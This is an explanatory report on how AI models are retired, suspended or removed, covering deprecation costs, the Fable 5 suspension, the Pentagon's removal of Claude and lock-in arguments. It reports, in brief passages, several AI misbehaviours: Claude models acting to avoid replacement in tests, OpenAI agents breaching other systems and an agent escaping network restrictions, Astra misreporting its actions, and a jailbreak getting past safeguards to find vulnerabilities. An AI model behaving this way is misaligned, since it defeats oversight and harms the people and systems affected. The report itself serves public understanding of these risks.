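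Some differences cause an immediate error. GPT-5 has a setting for how much it reasons before answering, and one permitted value is "minimal". TecAdmin reports that two of the recommended replacements, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, don't list that value. They also differ in how they handle tools, which are other programs a developer can let a model call, perhaps to look up a policy number. Code that calls tools through OpenAI's older interface won't work with Terra, and works with Luna only if reasoning is off. Luna reasons by default, so a website plug-in that nobody has updated since 2024 could fail even if its owner enters the new model's name correctly.

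Changes in the answers are harder to notice. If the old model always wrote dates as 2026-03-04 and the new one writes "4 March 2026", a person can read either, but a program expecting the first format may reject the record or store it wrongly. On OpenAI's developer forum, people have asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there is a "genuine behavioral replacement". Others report that a newer voice model works worse in languages other than English, or fear that losing an image model will change the look of a game. These complaints come from people who had or expected trouble, so they don't show how common it is.

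A provider can hide a retirement by automatically sending requests to a newer model. OpenAI did this in ChatGPT, where old conversations continued on a successor. In its API, requests to a retired model fail. An error stops the claims tool but alerts its developers, whereas an automatic substitute could put wrong dates into thousands of records before anybody noticed.

Fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, stop working on the same day as the model they were built from. The customer can't transfer that training to the successor and has to repeat it. Repeating it is also becoming difficult at OpenAI, which is closing self-serve fine-tuning to its last existing customers around the turn of the year. Sometimes there is no successor. OpenAI scheduled its video model Sora 2 for removal from the API in September 2026 without listing a replacement.

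### What a migration costs

Barking Iguana's *Surviving a Model Deprecation on Bedrock*, a guide by a software developer, describes how a team can move safely to a new model. The team keeps a few hundred real inputs with answers it knows to be correct, and runs both models on them. It adjusts the instructions until the new model does well enough, then sends it perhaps 5% of live requests and watches for problems before moving the rest. The team has to do all this while the old model still works, because afterwards it can't compare the two or switch back. On Bedrock it must also keep sending the old model occasional requests, or it may lose access under the 15-day rule.

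In the guide's invented example, a new model sorts customer messages the same way as the old one in 97% of test cases. At that rate, a company with 10,000 messages a month would have 300 sorted differently. The team in the example traces the disagreements to ambiguous messages about bills and accounts, and fixes them by clarifying its definitions and adding two examples.

The running cost also changes. TecAdmin compares OpenAI's prices on 1 December 2026, and the last column here shows what the claims tool's 100,000 letters a month would cost at those prices.

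| Old model | Recommended replacement | Old price per million tokens, input / output | New price | Claims tool's monthly bill |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $1.25 / $10.00 | $2.00 / $10.00 | $550 → $700 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.25 / $2.00 | $1.00 / $5.00 | $110 → $350 |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-6 Luna | $0.05 / $0.40 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $22 → $35 |
| o3 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 / $8.00 | $2.00 / $10.00 | $640 → $700 |

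All four replacements cost more in this example, but the firm doesn't have to follow OpenAI's recommendation. If Luna can do the work of GPT-5 mini, the bill falls from $110 to $35. The table's costs are also calculated with the same number of tokens for each model, but actual usage may differ. A model that reasons before it answers produces extra tokens, and the customer pays for those too. Digital Matters gives the same warning about moving from GPT-4o to Luna, even though Luna is cheaper per token.

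For a small customer, staff time probably matters more than the price of tokens. Suppose a developer takes two weeks to test and adjust the claims tool, at a cost of $6,000. Moving from GPT-5 mini to Terra adds $240 a month, so this work costs as much as 25 months of the increase. If the firm has to repeat the work every 16 months, the cost averages $375 a month, more than the new model's entire bill. A customer with a hundred times as many letters would pay $24,000 a month more for Terra, and the work would be a minor expense.

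The recommended replacement can change while developers are migrating. In November 2026, OpenAI's schedule still listed GPT-6.1 Sol as the successor to GPT-5, but by 1 December it listed GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI was also closing Evals, its service for testing models, on 30 November, 11 days before GPT-5's shutdown. Developers who kept their test cases there had to move them to another tool while choosing a new model.

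A migration like this is far easier than replacing a state's COBOL system, and most operators can finish one in weeks or months. The greater danger is that nobody knows the migration is needed. OpenAI emails customers who use a retiring model and publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check. But a small business's website may have a plug-in that uses GPT-4o mini because a contractor chose that model in 2024. If the contractor pays for the model through their own account, OpenAI's warning may go to them instead of the business. Digital Matters advises owners to search the website's database as well as its code, because many plug-ins store the model's name in the database.

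### Keeping the weights

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and records its answers. These measures are partly for safety, because some Claude models had acted to avoid being replaced in tests with fictional scenarios. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will make such behaviour less likely.

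Storing a retired model's weights makes retirement reversible in principle. If the model turned out to be essential to some hospital system, Anthropic could load the weights onto suitable machines and run it again. Researchers could also study an old model after a fault came to light. But the commitment to store the weights gives customers no right to use them. A firm whose tool stops working on the retirement date still has to find another model, because Anthropic retires models to avoid the cost of running them, and storing the weights doesn't reduce that cost.

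## Withdrawing an AI model in an emergency

A scheduled retirement gives customers some time to test a replacement, but a provider that learns its model is helping criminals or endangering users may want to stop it the same day. The provider has options other than shutting the model down, but in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to shut down two models.

### Responses short of shutdown

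*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early proposal for what a provider should do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. It adapts the methods security teams use to handle computer break-ins and sorts the possible responses into five groups. The last column of the table applies each group to the insurance claims tool from earlier examples.

| Response | What the provider might do | Possible effect on the claims tool |
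|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Block people who misuse the model, or admit only approved customers | None, if the software firm is approved |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Letters wait in a queue |
| Limit capabilities | Filter dangerous answers, or shorten the text the model can take in | The longest letters fail |
| Limit uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or stop the model from operating other programs | Summaries continue, but the model can't look up policy numbers |
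| Shut down | Remove the model from the market, cut its power or destroy it | Every request fails |

A provider can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, people use a model to run a campaign against the government of a small country. The provider brings back an hourly cap on requests but exempts customers such as emergency services and energy companies. In another scenario, attackers learn to defeat a model's filters faster than the provider can repair them. The provider considers keeping approved customers connected, but cuts everyone off because it decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

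Providers had used some of these measures by 2023. OpenAI, for example, had blocked users in Italy and had taken offline a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate. The proposal covers only models whose provider controls access. O'Brien and colleagues describe such restrictions as largely unenforceable for open-source models.

O'Brien and colleagues also warn that companies will be less willing to pull a model that customers have built into many applications. A shutdown could break those applications and, in some industries, cause deaths. It could also send customers to a less cautious competitor. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it.

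They advise providers to arrange fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, with safety-critical customers in advance, and to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model. But they list the concrete harm from withdrawing a model as a question for future research, so their warning is a forecast with little evidence behind it. The commercial pressure, at least, is real. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers to a more capable rival.

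### What providers now promise

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the 2023 list of responses. Providers have since made firmer commitments about parts of the process. In August 2026, OpenAI gave its staff 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity that caused it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The rule covers certain training and testing of OpenAI's more capable models, and the company extended it to any use of its Astra model with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

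Anthropic's commitments concern jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it promised to begin countermeasures immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid. It was also setting up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock, and was drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

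These commitments deal more with stopping internal work and adding safeguards than with when to withdraw a released model from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about when to pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some training in August, while Anthropic said that month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report.

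### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a US government export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

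In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) recorded when the model stopped responding. His program sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 9:58 p.m. and returned an error at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The error message contained an instruction to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

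The order was a restriction on users, the first group in the 2023 list, but it became a shutdown because Anthropic couldn't tell which users it covered. O'Brien and colleagues had pointed out that a provider may not know who uses its customers' products unless it requires those customers to verify their users and share the data. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the research firm Forrester, makes a similar point about the suspension. If Anthropic and its customers had been able to exclude foreign nationals, US citizens could have kept using the models. But collecting citizenship details from every user would be a large intrusion, and the companies that resell Anthropic's models would have to do it too.

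### The reason and the objection

The government did not explain its security concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic later wrote that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic complied but objected publicly the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic wrote that no provider can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost all new models from the leading companies. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a legal process that is transparent and based on technical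 facts.

Anthropic's later tests support part of this objection. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models Anthropic named, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and most of the public account of the jailbreak comes from the company. The government may also have worried about what else the jailbreak could make the model do. Anthropic reports that US Department of Commerce researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

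O'Brien and colleagues recommend readily using mild measures, such as a filter, and keeping shutdown for serious cases, because false alarms are harmful. By that standard, the order looks excessive if Anthropic's account is accurate. But an official who couldn't yet tell how serious the jailbreak was might still have preferred to stop the model before investigating, especially when the model had been on sale for only three days.

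### What customers did without the models

The error message suggested moving to Opus 4.8, and many customers could do so, but nobody seems to have counted how many did. Forrester judged that the suspension probably did little harm to large organisations, because many had been testing Fable 5 but most had not yet built it into their products. This was an analyst's early assessment, not a survey. Anthropic's "hundreds of millions" presumably refers to people who could use the model, since very few can have come to depend on it in three days.

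Some companies may have depended on Fable 5 without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, notes that some software automatically adopts a provider's newest model. A company using such software could have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday and received errors on Friday night without anyone having chosen the model. Greenberg Traurig told companies to search their internal tools, sales systems and programming software for anything that might still call either model, and to disable it or redirect its requests. It also warned that companies might need to check even a switch to Opus 4.8 against their promises to customers or the rules of a regulated industry.

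Organisations using Mythos 5 had less choice, because they valued it for abilities that Anthropic's safeguards block in Fable 5. Some prominent security specialists asked the government to reverse the order. On 26 June, two weeks after they had lost access, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again.

### The classifier added for the return

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible.

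Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of dangerous use. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead of Fable 5.

The new classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic gives no rate for these false alarms, but they could far outnumber the attacks stopped. Suppose, using invented numbers, that programmers send a million requests a day and 100 of them use the technique. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags one harmless request in 200 will stop 99 attacks and about 5,000 legitimate requests. Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, so programmers lose some quality but still have a working service.

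Anthropic also promised designated government agencies earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It isn't clear how much the classifier and these promises each contributed to the government's decision.

### How far the case can be generalised

The suspension shows that a provider can stop a widely available hosted model within hours, even when the provider disagrees with the reason for stopping it. Adobe's block on Flash Player, by contrast, did not affect old copies.

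The case offers much less evidence about withdrawing a model that is too embedded to retire, because Fable 5 was three days old and customers still had the older models they had been using the week before. A government might hesitate to issue the same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year, particularly if the alternatives shared the fault and had to be removed too. Forrester warns that the next suspension may not come so soon after a launch. The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude is a closer test of what happens when users have had time to build on a model.

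Anthropic was also obeying an order, so the case doesn't show whether a provider would withdraw a profitable model voluntarily. If anything, Anthropic's public objection suggests that it would have kept Fable 5 available while it repaired the safeguard.

### Legal powers to order a withdrawal

According to Greenberg Traurig, the June order was the first known US use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model on national security grounds. It was a clumsy way to withdraw a model because it covered only foreign nationals. A company able to check nationality could have obeyed it while leaving the model available to every US citizen.

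*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that US lawmakers want developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models when severe risks arise. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for an order against OpenAI that would, among other things, ban it from developing new models without additional safeguards. That ban would restrict future models but wouldn't withdraw existing ones.

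The European Commission has the clearest power to order a withdrawal. Under the European Union's AI Act, it supervises providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The official text of *Article 93*, on the AI Act Service Desk, allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

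The Commission would normally take several steps before requiring a provider to withdraw a model. It can require documents from the provider under Article 91 and test the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. It may then open a structured dialogue, in which the provider of a model that poses large-scale risks can offer to reduce them. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Providers risk a fine for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

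This process is likely to take longer than the US order, which took effect the day it arrived. The Commission also has few people to carry it out. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But a provider could probably obey a European order without shutting the model down worldwide. Estimating which country a request comes from, as OpenAI did when it blocked Italy, is far easier than determining a user's citizenship.

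Older models and open-weight models would be harder for the Commission to withdraw. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that providers have extra time to comply for models released before August 2025. Customers have also had the longest time to build on these models. The Act covers open-weight models that pose large-scale risks, but a recall would not reach downloaded copies.

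The Commission has mentioned recalls in public but does not appear to have ordered one. On 11 September 2026, after several incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems, a journalist asked what the Commission could do. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

The European Commission's first formal step had been milder. In late August it sent AI companies requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, which went to developers of some of the most advanced models, and another about copyright and training data, which went to more than 30 companies. Arab 48 instead says the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security, and adds that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.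 On 2 December, Mätzler was still advising companies on how to handle these requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### OpenAI's pauses and its customers

OpenAI paused some of its work for safety reasons in August and September 2026, but there is no sign that either pause took a released model away from paying customers. The August pause concerned training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needed stronger safeguards after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to SmarterX, a company that advises businesses on AI.

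The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have access to the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI was probably referring to its internal work. Inference means running a model to get answers, so the phrase could include customers' requests, but neither IANS nor The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that any customer lost access.

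That month, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan for a different reason. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that demand for Astra exceeded the company's computing capacity. Existing subscribers kept their plans, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI上演“疯狂星期四”，四大发布，一个关停* (2026).

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which customers had been due to get, because the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without the user's permission. OpenAI lost sales and perhaps some customers, but the cancellation broke nobody's product because OpenAI had found the faults before anyone depended on the model. Collingridge thought developers of a new technology usually lack such early knowledge.

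## Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems

Few customers had built anything on Fable 5 before its suspension, but the US Department of Defense had been using earlier Claude models since 2024 when it decided in February 2026 to remove them. It gave itself six months and took a little over seven. The department ordered the removal itself and Anthropic went to court over it, so the case is better evidence of how hard it is for an operator to stop using a model than of whether a provider could withdraw one.

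### How Claude became part of Maven

In June 2024, Anthropic announced that it was the first AI company to put leading models on the government's classified networks (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Congressional Research Service). In July 2025, Anthropic and three other US companies each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. But Claude remained the only model authorised for classified work until early 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thought Anthropic's rivals had done less to place their own engineers with customers.

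Many staff used Claude through the Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir runs. Analysts gathered satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre. They often used the system to produce one-page reports for their superiors.

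Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies military AI at Georgetown University, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software. Staff used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and it had no connection to weapons. That should have made Claude easier to remove than a COBOL system that calculates a state's benefits, since Maven would still have its images and maps without Claude.

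In January 2026, after a US raid in Venezuela, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation. Anthropic described the question as routine. Michael took it as a sign that the department might lose a tool it could not replace. He recalled warning the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

### The order and the missed deadline

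The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not permit its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the negotiations failed.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that usually applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, and the military kept using Claude in that war, presumably because stopping at once looked worse than relying on a product its own leadership called a security risk.

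The six-month deadline passed on 27 August with Claude still in use. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (BBC report, carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). The BBC could not establish why the department had missed the deadline. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, received the same statement.

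*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a progress report Michael gave on 10 September. He qualified the October statement on 20 November, when CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes his answer.

| Period in 2026 | Who described it | Pentagon's use of Claude |
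|---|---|---|
| March | Unnamed staff and contractors | Some had stopped, others were delaying |
| 10 September | Michael | About 90% moved to other models, including all of Maven "months ago" |
| Late September | Unnamed contractors and former officials | Still in wide use, including in operations against Iran |
| 5 October | The department | None |
| 20 November | Michael | None for "war activities", supply-chain work or the uses Anthropic refuses |

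The September accounts are hard to reconcile. Michael acknowledged that some work still had to move, so Claude could have been in use somewhere late that month without contradicting him. But the BBC's sources said Claude was widely used, and named Maven as the platform that contained it. Some of them may have been describing Maven as it had been in the spring, or Michael may have been too optimistic. He also didn't say whether his 90% referred to systems, users or requests.

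His November answer does not rule out some other use of Claude, possibly in computer security. In May he had called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software flaws. In an October court filing, 17 former national security officials also mentioned the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The department had therefore removed Claude from most or all of its military work by 5 October, but whether it had removed every copy is less certain.

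### What held removal up

A new model has to pass a security review before it can run on a classified network, even if it does the same job as the old one. Joe Saunders, who heads the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor, unnamed in the Air Force Times report, expected recertification to take months. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

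The department also had few models to move to. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the order against Anthropic, and xAI made one too, but in early March the Pentagon was still trying to get Google's models approved. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from eight companies in classified systems. After an agreement, somebody still has to install the model, get it through review and connect it to the software people use.

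Staff and contractors had also built tools with Claude. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the department complained that they would lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data.

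Contractors also relied on Anthropic's products in ways the department could not see for itself. It ordered them to report the extent of this reliance and to begin winding it down. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, says some contractors were told to remove Claude from particular systems and from what they delivered to the government.

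Finally, some people delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows, which added to the work of removing it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to move to a rival quickly or remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

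Those who waited expected the ban to be lifted, which would make any work on migration a waste, much as some operators put off replacing software because they expect a free patch after support ends. They had some reason to expect this, since Trump met Anthropic's chief executive twice in the week before the October statement and praised him in public. But the order remained in force inside the Pentagon, and one official there said that staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this".

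### Whether swapping models is simple

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American in March that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", and the magazine wrote that the swap itself takes minutes. Palantir had a reason to reassure its customers, but the claim is believable for the swap alone. Maven sends text and data to a model and gets an answer back, so sending them to another approved model may need only a small change.

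The work around that step takes longer because instructions tuned to one model may not suit another. Suppose an analyst has spent months adjusting a workflow to stop Claude from merging two sightings of the same truck in drone reports. The new model may instead leave out a location when two reports disagree, so she has to test and adjust the workflow again.

Users also have to change their habits. Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. She worried that it would be slightly worse early in the transition, because people would keep checking for Claude's typical errors while the replacement made different ones. She expected the heaviest users to have the most trouble because they had built the most customised workflows.

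The statement came 220 days after the order, 39 days more than the six months allowed. That is well short of Saunders's 12 to 18 months, but he was talking about replacing a whole system, and the department kept Maven and changed the model inside it. The Pentagon's leaders were also eager for the change and had begun negotiating with other suppliers before or soon after the order, so several reviews could run at the same time.

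Removing a model also takes less time than replacing everything it did. An official told Reuters in March that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. If work like that never moved to another model, the department could meet its target without restoring the capabilities staff had lost. Saunders's estimate may have been too long for removing Claude but about right for getting equally useful replacements approved and working.

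It is unclear how good the replacements are. Michael told reporters in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong incentive to present the move as a success. In March an unnamed contractor had called Claude the best model and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, because the companies released new models in between, but neither offered measurements.

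Much of what is known about the delay comes from anonymous sources, many of whom had used Claude, liked it and resented the order. They are reliable on what they had built and why they were reluctant to remove it, but less reliable on how long removal had to take. After the October statement, Kahn argued that the delay showed AI models are "not just plug and play". She is probably right, but the delay alone doesn't show how technically difficult removal was, because a war was on and some users were waiting for a settlement.

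On 27 February, Claude was evidently too embedded in the Pentagon's systems for the Pentagon to stop using it without consequences its leaders would find unacceptable. By October, that was no longer the case. Michael has since said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any one supplier might fall behind the others.

### The court rulings

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. On 27 August, the day the six months expired, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the first designation was invalid under its statute and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary, *Supply Chain Risk Designation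 Upheld* (2026). She also ruled for Anthropic on the administration's wider federal restrictions, so an agency outside the Pentagon that had delayed moving off Claude may no longer have had to do so.

The ruling did not keep Claude in the Pentagon's systems, because the second designation remained. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one. Steptoe explains that the majority required only a reasonable finding of risk, not evidence that Anthropic meant harm. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as Federal Times reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

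The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude once it was in place. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. If the government was right to drop the claim, Anthropic probably could not have switched off the copy on the classified network the way it switched off Fable 5. The copy was closer to installed software, and the department worried about refusals already trained into it and changes that might arrive later.

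Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse expected the court to grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). A victory would lift the exclusion, but the Pentagon could still choose to buy from other companies.

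### OpenAI and Cursor

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would end access to its models for Cursor, a programming tool that lets developers choose among models from several companies. It proposed 12 November as the end date. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor that August.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because two businesses that now belong to SpaceX had broken agreements with OpenAI. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, and refused to supply future models in the meantime. That is less than half the six months' notice it promises before retiring a generally available model, but the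 promise doesn't cover a model that stays on sale to everyone else.

Developers would have lost less than the announcement suggested. The research firm IDC pointed out in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that they could still have used supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. The law would have given them little help, though. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), European rules on switching between cloud services protect customers only when the customer chooses to leave the provider.

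The cut-off never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November, the day it was due to end, without setting a new date. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement contains stronger protections on how customers use its models and their output, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

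OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. TechCrunch, as reported by Clubic, speculated that OpenAI wanted the revenue from a popular programming tool before its stock market listing, and that SpaceX wanted to protect an expensive purchase and perhaps rent computing capacity to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was technically unable to cut Cursor off, or that it feared serious harm to developers, who had other models and another way to reach OpenAI's. If the guesses are right, OpenAI backed down partly because leaving would have cost it money.

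Developers who ignored the August notice kept their models, and any who had spent the autumn moving to another tool didn't need to. Pentagon staff who also counted on a settlement lost Claude for their military work.

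## The argument that a dominant AI model could become impossible to withdraw

The Pentagon and Cursor's developers both had other models to move to. Users of a dominant AI model might not, and its provider might then feel forced to keep running a model it knew to be dangerous. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. Companies and public services build a few models into much of the economy.
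2. Somebody discovers a serious fault in one of these models only after that has happened.
3. The people who depend on the model can't switch to something else in time to avoid grave harm.
4. The provider, or the government, therefore leaves the model running.

All four have to be true of the same model, but they tend to occur together, since a model that much of the economy uses is harder to replace.

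### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closest to stating the whole argument. If finance, medicine or logistics relies on an AI system, an organisation with the legal authority and physical access to stop it may still find this very hard, because it has no workable alternative. The paper does not treat this as inevitable, since fallback systems and staff who still know the work would make stopping less disruptive. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of how companies supply and use AI, warns that hospitals, banks, shops and schools may all rely on the same few providers. When a model malfunctions, they could all be left with "no viable path forward" at once.

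*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger risk, that people could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence over their societies without any AI system seizing power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part, and that AI could remove this need. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to companies that handed decisions to AI, and people would stop learning skills they expected AI to take over.

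That is a different problem from withdrawing one faulty model. A bank that replaced one company's model with another's would have withdrawn the faulty one, but it would depend on AI as much as before. The account by Kulveit and colleagues is relevant to withdrawal mainly because of the lost skills, since a hospital can't go back to doing a job by hand if nobody there has learned how.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this loss of skill mathematically. It predicts that people's own ability drops suddenly once AI performs well enough, and that taking the AI away does not simply reverse the drop. According to the paper, the evidence so far supports only its figures for how fast skills decay. No long-term study has yet tested the sudden drop or the difficult recovery.

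*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. That may be a fair objection to a forecast about the whole of society, but it barely weakens the argument about withdrawal, because customers can come to depend on a model already on sale even if AI progresses no further. If progress slowed, providers would have less reason to replace their models, and customers would have longer to build on each one.

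### How concentrated the use of AI models is

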